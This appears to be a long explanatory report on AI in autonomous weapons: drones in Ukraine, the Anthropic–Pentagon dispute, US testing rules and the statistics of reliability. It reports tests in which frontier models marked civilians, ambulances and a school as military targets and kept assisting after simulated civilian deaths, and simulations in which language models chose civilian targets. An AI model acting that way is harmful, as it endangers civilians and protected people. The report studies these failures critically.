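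According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the investigation found that Russian operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station. The software then selected an object there, probably the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. But the drone failed to get around a building beside the station, hit the wall and exploded.

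Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that these drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the drones. These cost a few hundred dollars, and robotics developers often use them to process images. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed hardware was its own and said it does not sell the product in Russia, though resellers offer it.

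Ukrainian experts could read the data because the Russians had not encrypted it. They found pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack. These included propane tanks and, according to the Ukrainian outlet Censor.net (*Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*), petrol stations.

Only some of this evidence concerns the selection of targets:

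| Finding | What it supports | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signal | Nobody steered the drone | The drone followed a programmed route to fixed coordinates |
| Camera, computer and terrain pictures | The drone processed images in flight | It used the images only to navigate |
| Code with types of object to attack | The software selected the target | It only refined the aim at a place that people had chosen |

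Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes the point about the antenna explicitly. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and what is known about it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza attributes the code to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but Russia had sent many such drones at the city. The reporters photographed computers from two unexploded drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

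If the account is right, the drone meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because people chose the place and the class of object, and the software chose the specific object. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on Ukraine, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita adds that her judgement holds only if the findings are confirmed.

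### Did the software fail?

The strike is not a clear example of brittleness, although the drone missed its probable target and distribution shift could have contributed. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert from Kharkiv, told the newspaper that the system had been trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. A model trained on simulated petrol stations might well do worse at a real one.

But no published finding shows that the software mistook a person, a car or a building for a propane tank. It may have recognised the tanks correctly and then planned a bad path, as in Cummings's fourth category of car crashes. The cause could also be the steering, the wind or damage to the drone. Investigators would need at least the recorded video and the software's outputs from the last seconds of flight to tell these causes apart.

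If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have found the propane tanks, flown around the building and exploded beside them at a petrol station with people nearby, possibly killing more than three. More varied training data or better calibration would have made this outcome more likely. The danger to civilians came from a decision to send the drone to a petrol station in a city with instructions to attack the tanks there.

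This case alone is therefore not enough to justify a ban on unpredictable weapons, since the drone's choice of target may have been entirely predictable to the people who launched it. It is also poor evidence that testing will solve the problem, because a test that measured only whether the drone attacks propane tanks would count such an attack as a success.

### A reported Ukrainian test

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukrainian drones had selected and killed Russian soldiers without human control two years earlier. He said a military unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar programmed ten quadcopters to fly 3 to 5 km to the front, which took about ten minutes. The drones then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which software searched an area and attacked what it found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes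 him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He said there was no video link.

Afterwards, people inspected the area with other drones. Kokhanovskyy described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware. No recording of the attack exists. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* adds that he supplied the technology but did not oversee the test.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will, and that weapons without a data link can leave little evidence. Even if the account is accurate, it explains what happened to at most about three of the ten drones. The others may have found nothing, crashed or hit something that the later flight missed, so the test gives no usable error rate.

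A drone told to attack everything in an area needs a less capable classifier than one told to attack only tanks. If only enemy soldiers are there, the software doesn't have to distinguish them from civilians, and mistaking one type of truck for another matters little. Civilians' safety then depends mainly on whether the commander is right about who is in the area and whether the drone stays inside it. But the drone would also attack soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. One Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he saw no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, only drones, until he surrendered.

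### Kyiv's policy

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and a person must take part in identifying and confirming the target. Kokhanovskyy said this ban was why his technology had not come into wide use. Major Danylo Polozhukho, an officer in a drone unit not involved in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator in control.

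Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea. Digital Trends reports that the targets were fuel storage sites and military equipment, and that Fedorov said the tests had killed no civilians. The tests are hard to reconcile with the ban unless it exempts trials. Kokhanovskyy also said that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules.

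### Why developers keep an operator

Ukrainian developers give practical reasons for leaving the final decision to a person. One is that automatic targeting misses many targets because of camouflage, according to Ihor Matviyuk of the drone company Aero Center. An operator may notice fresh tracks leading to a heap of branches, or remember seeing a vehicle there the day before.

Another reason is the risk to civilians. In an Air Force Times article, Matviyuk told Military Times that a strike always requires the operator's command "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone company interviewed for the article said it also leaves the final decision to a person. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* also mentions the danger to a unit's own side. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers can use similar vehicles a short distance apart, so correctly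 identifying a vehicle as a truck may not establish which side it belongs to.

Developers have an interest in saying this, because their government requires an operator and foreign buyers may too. But camouflage also gives them a commercial reason to keep a human operator, since a drone that misses half of its targets is a poor product. Anthony King of the University of Exeter told New Scientist that human control is still more effective at this stage of the war.

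This reason will weaken if recognition improves, and Matviyuk himself supports using people less and less to operate drones. Aero Center is developing an air-defence system called ALITA, with 64 interceptor drones that launch automatically and fly at up to 450 km/h. According to RBC-Ukraine, an operator will still give the final command for each attack, but two people will run the whole system. During a large raid, they might have to approve dozens of attacks within minutes, as quickly as the US targeter who kept clicking "accept" in Maven. Most of the targets would be drones over open ground or in open sky, but ALITA is also meant to shoot down helicopters, which both sides fly with crews.

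## General-purpose AI models and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The attack drones in Ukraine run small models that recognise a short list of targets. General-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, learn from large collections of text and images, and the same model can write code, summarise intelligence reports and describe a photograph. Developers call the most capable ones frontier models. Because their training data are so varied, general-purpose models might cope better than a small classifier with unforeseen conditions. In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about whether these models are reliable enough to control a weapon.

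### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that the military already used Claude widely, for example in intelligence analysis and operational planning. He refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

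He objected to surveillance mainly on principle and to weapons mainly on technical grounds. He wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons today. He also thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said the Pentagon had turned down Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable. He added that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist.

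Amodei's claim could therefore stop being true as models improve. It is hard to say when, because he gave no error rate and named no test that a model would have to pass.

Anthropic later published results on a narrower task. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle that the test had already marked as the target. Each model's software flew 60 launches in each of nine settings. The best results came from Claude Opus 5:

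| Setting | Launches that hit the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Parked car in colours that stood out | 80% |
| Car moving at road speed | 47% |
| Moving car, with clutter beside the road | 30% |
| Car in drab colours | 8% |

No model consistently solved the settings with camouflage, decoys or a driver who tried to escape. These figures don't measure brittleness directly, because the models could test and revise their software in each setting. The software also only had to steer towards a given target, which is easier than choosing one. But a buyer who saw only the first result would have badly overestimated how well the software would perform against a drab car.

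### The Pentagon's case for all lawful uses

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports on a podcast in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave his side of the dispute. He described a scenario in which the military has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to pick out the missile by eye, and that an autonomous counterattack in space would carry little risk. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

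Michael said that Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and another for drone swarms, but that he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. The Pentagon therefore asked AI companies to permit all lawful uses. He also wanted a supplier that would not back out halfway through. Anthropic disputes parts of his account and says the protections it sought were narrow.

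Michael's examples are good arguments for some autonomous weapons, but they involve defence against incoming missiles and drones, where there are few civilians to hit and holding fire can be fatal. They don't show that a general-purpose model can pick targets in a city. His main argument doesn't depend on that, because it concerns who should decide when a model is ready. The Pentagon could agree that Claude is unreliable today and still want its own officials, rather than a supplier, to make that decision. Michael said the military was developing procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

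The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon applied the label in early March. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael.

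### What the courts decided

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), 10 U.S.C. § 3252 concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, while 41 U.S.C. § 4713 covers any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon's use of § 3252 against Anthropic was unlawful.

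The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the case under the second law, first refused to suspend the Pentagon's ban while the case continued, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. On 25 September it upheld the ban by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate".

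Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position". Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the judges delayed the ruling's effect. By November, the Pentagon had nevertheless removed Anthropic's models from its defence platforms, except for some intelligence work, according to a BBC report cited in *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV.

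The ruling does not settle whether Claude could identify targets accurately. Amodei used "reliable" to mean that a model makes few dangerous mistakes, while the Pentagon wanted a model that would carry out any lawful task. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. According to PJ Media, the court record describes cases in which Claude refused government requests to assess threats or work with classified documents. Removing such refusals would make Claude more dependable for a commander but no better at telling a school from a barracks.

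### Khlaaf's stronger claim

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that generative models are unfit for targeting in any role. She says they often reach only 50% accuracy, are unlikely to solve tasks outside their training data, and make up answers, which she considers an inherent property of probabilistic models. She does not object to every military use of AI. In an interview with Democracy Now! in August 2026, she pointed out that armed forces have used AI since the 1960s and that the recent change is the use of language models in targeting decisions.

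The 50% figure is a weak basis for such a general claim, because accuracy varies widely between tasks and models. Anthropic asked models to work out, without a search tool, where 6,000 photographs were taken. Its Mythos Preview model had a median error of 37 km. In an earlier study that used different pictures, champion players of the online location-guessing game GeoGuessr had a median error of 151 km. The model's results were similar for photographs taken after its training data ended, so memorised pictures probably don't explain them. But it placed only 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km of their true location, which would be far too inaccurate for aiming a weapon.

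Khlaaf has a better argument, which doesn't depend on any single figure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that general-purpose models should meet the same assurance standards as other defence and safety-critical systems, with established limits on acceptable risk. Under such standards, a developer has to show that errors are rare enough before the military uses the system. Training on more data may well make some errors rarer, but the developer would still have to show this for the targets and conditions in question.

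Khlaaf also argues that if Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, as Anthropic says, it is too unreliable for decision support. Whether this follows depends on how many of the model's mistakes human reviewers catch. If a model proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, reviewers who catch 80 of the mistakes leave 20 wrong targets, but reviewers who catch only five leave 95. The army targeter who kept clicking "accept" in Maven was closer to the second case. Khlaaf's argument is therefore strongest when reviewers are rushed or have no information of their own.

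### The Vals tests

On 17 November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, which tests whether frontier models would help to find targets. Vals researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* lists most of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7.

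For the first experiment, Jaff and Ozerov built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. It contained soldiers and armoured vehicles, but also civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in the scene to imitate attack, bomber and observer drones. They used another model to make the pictures more realistic and added some real footage from the war. They then asked each model to mark the military targets.

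NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* and Albeu give the share of responses to plain requests in which each model marked at least one target:

| Developer | Model | Marked at least one target |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 78% |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | 78% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 71% |
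| Anthropic | Sonnet 5.5 | 36% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 6% |

These percentages include correct answers, such as a box around a tank, so a high percentage does not mean that a model often marked civilians. In the study's examples, however, Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers.

In the second experiment, models looked at a series of drone pictures and reported whether people were visible. After a positive report, the next picture showed the results of a strike. Most models continued after seeing casualties. Opus 5.5 stopped after its reports had led to simulated strikes on four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. The experiment tested whether a model would keep taking part, rather than whether it could recognise what it saw, because an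 accurate report could still lead to a strike.

The third experiment used real satellite images from 2024 and 2025 of Minab, in southern Iran, where an elementary school stands beside a military compound. By then, a wall had separated the two for years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The researchers asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives and counted an answer against the model if a marked point or box fell on the school building.

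Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of the 32 trials, or 69%. The highest rate for a model from any other company was about half that, and OpenAI's three models never marked it. With so few trials, the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from roughly 51% to 82%, and a model that never marked the school could still have a true rate of up to about 11%. Chance therefore does not explain the gap between Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's models. But these intervals only cover repeats of the same requests. All the trials concern one school, next to a real military site, and results for another school might be quite different.

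### Willingness and accuracy

A model can avoid marking the school in two ways. It can recognise that the building is not a military objective, or it can decline to mark anything. The result combines both:

share of trials that mark the school = share that mark any target × share of those that include the school

NDTV reports that Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of satellite responses. If this figure covers the same trials, about three quarters of the responses that marked a target included the school (0.69 / 0.92 = 0.75). Its predecessor Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, marked a target in 6% of responses, so its score could not have been higher than 6%. The increase shows that Anthropic's models became much more likely to mark targets, but not that they became worse at recognising schools. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%.

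OpenAI's result of zero is ambiguous for the same reason. Refusal rates depended on how the researchers framed the task, and under a different framing all three OpenAI models sometimes marked the school.

Vals links the change in Anthropic's models to the company's January 2026 rewrite of the constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. According to NDTV, Vals found that the new version dropped the old one's emphasis on peacefulness. The explanation is plausible, but much else probably changed between the two models, and Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly address Vals's claim.

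Vals AI states that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real military work. To estimate accuracy, researchers would have to count missed soldiers as well as wrongly marked civilians, include only trials in which the model answered, and compare the results with those of trained analysts who saw the same pictures. They would also need to test the versions that armed forces use, because Vals tested commercial models, and the government versions may refuse less and have different training.

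A general-purpose model may also be impractical inside a drone. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that slow responses and limited onboard computing make real-time targeting difficult. Vals sees a more immediate risk in using these models to label large amounts of combat video for training smaller models. If the labels marked ambulances as military vehicles, a smaller model would learn the same mistake, and testing it on held-out video labeled the same way would not reveal the error.

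### The developers' replies

Anthropic said the examples clearly broke its rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that it had begun work on further safeguards before the study. In October, it had already announced rules against using Claude to build targeting software or weaponise drones. It called the results unacceptable but said the tests assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in a real operation. It also repeated that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

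OpenAI said it prohibits the uses that Vals simulated, suspends accounts that break its rules, and is developing more safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said its models are not designed for such purposes and that it forbids their use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg.

These replies mostly describe rules and how users are punished for breaking them. No automatic filter blocked any of the requests in the study, although the same companies use such filters for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Part of the explanation, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), is that frontier developers set most of their own safety standards, and the tests they use to decide whether to release a model do not cover international law or military decision support.

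### Choosing a civilian target knowingly

A model may also select a civilian target without misreading an image. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for opposing countries and chose from a list of actions over several turns. He compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, which newer models have since replaced.

All three models selected civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. A score for the civilian harm that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test with only one question per crisis would have missed this increase.

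The study shows that general-purpose models could differ widely in the targets they chose, at least in 2025. Its rates are weak evidence about current models, and Drinkall does not claim that they predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. The results also depend on the catalogue, because a model can choose a civilian target only if the designer includes one. The simulation is still a useful complement to image tests, since better object recognition would not have prevented these choices.

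### The strike on the Minab school

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's statement and on the first day of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

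Reporting on the investigation mainly blames an outdated target record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Officials reviewed the site several times without updating the record. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

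Senior US officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System in the wider campaign to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Claude at the time, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has established publicly that Claude or any other part of Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority or misread an image of it.

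Accounts of the software's role differ. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited people who blamed human error. In September, Bloomberg reported that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, with some US Central Command staff depending too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts can be reconciled, because trusting software too much is also a human error. In November, a Pentagon official still declined to comment, citing the investigation.

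If the reporting is right, the error behind the strike looks more like a wrong label than a failure under distribution shift. A model that ranked the records in the database correctly could still have put the school near the top. Human review would also have been a weak safeguard if the reviewers relied on the same outdated record. Experts cited by Semafor said reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for computer vision to compare satellite images over time, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had overseen Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

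Some targeting experts hope that AI can catch such mistakes by comparing target records with public sources such as Google Maps. The Vals result is a reason for caution, since Opus 5.5 marked the school in most trials even with recent images. But that test involved searching satellite images for military objectives, which is a different task from checking whether a record is out of date. If a public map names the school, software can flag the conflict with the target record without recognising the school from above.

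## The US directive on testing and approving autonomous weapons

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted its own officials to decide when a model is ready for use in a weapon. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the main rules for that decision. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It is based on the assumption that armed forces can keep brittleness within acceptable limits if they test weapons realistically, use them only as tested, and let people exercise enough judgment over the use of force.

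The 2023 directive was the first major update to the original 2012 policy, according to Paul Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Scharre, a defence analyst, led the working group that drafted the original.

### What the directive requires

Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Testers have to check that any AI in the weapon is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

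After the first operational tests, the armed service that owns the weapon must test changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. It must also monitor the weapon and its surroundings for changes that call for more tests. The requirement to test changes fits the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that a retrained model can fail in conditions the old one handled well.

Commanders may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval, so the weapon in effect has an operational design domain. They can easily apply this rule to places and seasons, but nobody can list every vehicle the weapon might encounter in a given place and season.

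The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The directive doesn't quantify those levels, and it leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to later work under the official in charge of research and engineering.

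The directive's central phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean a person has to approve each attack, since the directive allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the area, the time and the class of target.

### Senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, when they check the design and test plans. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second, when they check the test results, operator training and monitoring arrangements.

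An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier approval. If the Air Force program that failed after a change of sensor and angle had been part of an autonomous weapon, those changes would probably have required a new review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, though not from testing. One is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. Most of the Ukrainian drones that steer themselves to a target marked by a person would therefore be exempt. The reported "Terminator mode", in which software searched an area and attacked whatever it found, would not be exempt.

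Another exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacking equipment while an operator supervises and can intervene. It probably includes the anti-drone laser that Emil Michael described. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

It is hard to tell how well the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which found no weapon known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked again in 2023, a defence official declined to comment on individual weapons. Programmes may have gone through the review in secret or kept an operator in charge to avoid it.

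Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on development.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the directive. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the update should account for AI's rapidly changing capabilities.

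The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version of the directive by mid-November, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. But the Pentagon doesn't announce every change. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which republishes a Bloomberg report. The new doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

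The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether weapons have met the standards. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so testing can continue, but fewer people outside the services now check it.

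Hegseth has also shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo he signed on 28 September 2026. He reissued it in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Under the memo, a military service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must also use test results from other parts of the government to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat.

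This avoids wasted work when conditions are the same. But two bases can face the same drone in different surroundings, and a camera tested over desert may not work as well over a snowy town. Whether officials treat a new location as a material change will matter a lot for systems that use learned recognition.

The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using a system. This is reasonable, since soldiers can die before a useful defence is approved.

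### What trials without failures can prove

Suppose a weapon has an unknown failure rate p, and each trial is independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. One failure would raise it to about 1.6%. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

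This calculation is valid only if the trials match the conditions of use. Suppose 90% of use falls in the tested conditions, where the failure rate is at most 1%. The other 10% falls in untested conditions where the weapon fails 75% of the time, the error rate in the Air Force's second test. The overall rate can then reach

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 75% = 8.4%

Another 3,000 trials in the original conditions would lower the first term but not the second.

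Testers could run 300 trials in each condition, but five kinds of terrain, four seasons, and day or night make 40 combinations, which would require 12,000 trials. If engineers retrain the software when an enemy changes its camouflage, the results may no longer apply. The directive calls for modelling and simulation whenever feasible. Simulation makes repeated tests cheaper but covers only conditions that someone has modelled.

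Trials may also not be independent. Suppose a classifier works on most days but fails completely in a kind of light that occurs on one day in 100. If testers run 300 trials over ten days, they have a 90% chance of missing that light. They would need to spread the trials over about 300 days to have the usual 95% confidence of encountering it.

Repeated tuning makes this worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that engineers train on data from many environments but validate only in temperate parts of Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images.

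### Lohn's tests at increasing distance from the training data

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, proposed measuring how performance falls as conditions move away from the training data. He compared AI with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for critical equipment, each of which corresponds roughly to a tolerable failure rate. One general industrial standard has four levels for equipment that operates only occasionally. The last column below applies the 3/n rule to them:

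| Safety integrity level | Approximate failure rate per use | Trials without failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Lohn pointed out that the best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in 100 images even on familiar data, so they reached only the lowest level. Systems that run continuously face a harder standard. At ten images per second, a classifier would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail only once in 1,000 hours, a rate that aviation accepts only for low-risk systems. (This counts every wrong label as a failure, although a system that combines many frames could often correct one.)

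Lohn then altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or covering part of the picture, each at ten levels of severity. He tested five standard networks on the altered pictures without retraining the networks. Accuracy often fell gradually, and under one kind of blur it levelled off well above chance. He concluded that "brittle" exaggerates how suddenly these networks fail.

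The shape of the decline depended on both the alteration and the network. Many small patches, like falling snow, did more damage than one large patch covering about the same area. Two networks handled changes in brightness comparatively well, while two others handled noise better. A tester would therefore need a separate curve for each kind of change.

To turn such curves into a safety estimate, Lohn suggested sorting conditions into levels such as "near-distribution" and "far OOD", then estimating how often each would occur and how often the system would fail there. Suppose the estimates for a weapon are:

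| Distance from training data | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Near | 6% | 5% | 0.30% |
| Moderate | 3% | 20% | 0.60% |
| Far | 1% | 75% | 0.75% |

The overall failure rate is 2.55%. If the front moves, and the far conditions rise from 1% to 5% of use while the familiar ones fall to 86%, the rate more than doubles to about 5.5%.

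This is more informative than a single accuracy figure because it shows which assumptions matter most. It also gives an estimate for cases when a system has no safe way to stop. Lohn notes that a car without a steering wheel has to act even when out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags the scene as unfamiliar.

The main difficulty is defining distance. Moving a tank from sand to grass makes no important difference to a person, but it reverses the answer of a classifier that relies on the ground. A blurred picture of a tank on sand looks more unusual to a person, yet that classifier may still get it right. The ImageNet tests by Taori and colleagues also suggest that artificial changes are a poor substitute for natural ones.

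Estimating how often each condition will occur is also harder in war. Lohn argues that general robustness is easier to achieve than resistance to attacks, because snow doesn't change how it falls to confuse an algorithm. An enemy chooses camouflage to confuse the algorithm, and can make the rarest condition in the table the most common.

### When every weapon has the same flaw

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the average failure rate does not fully describe the danger, because weapons that run the same software share the same flaws. Many of an army's weapons could therefore attack the wrong targets at once, including its own troops.

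Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object. If the failures are independent, about ten drones will fail, and the number will almost always be between two and 20. If they all fail under the same rare condition, which occurs in one operation in 100, the average is still ten failures per operation. But no drones fail in 99 of those operations, and in the other one all 1,000 attack the wrong objects.

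Soldiers make mistakes too, but their training, experience and eyesight differ. Lohn notes that this variety gives some protection against failure across a whole force. It also means that nobody can test every soldier in depth. Identical software lacks that protection, so a shared flaw is more dangerous until someone finds it. But testers can study one copy thoroughly, and engineers can fix a flaw in the whole fleet with one update.

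An army could reduce the risk by installing differently trained models on different drones. This might help with flaws that depend on the random starting point of training, such as those D'Amour and colleagues found. It would not help much if all the models learned the same shortcut because that shortcut gave the best score on the training data. The army would also have to test each model separately.

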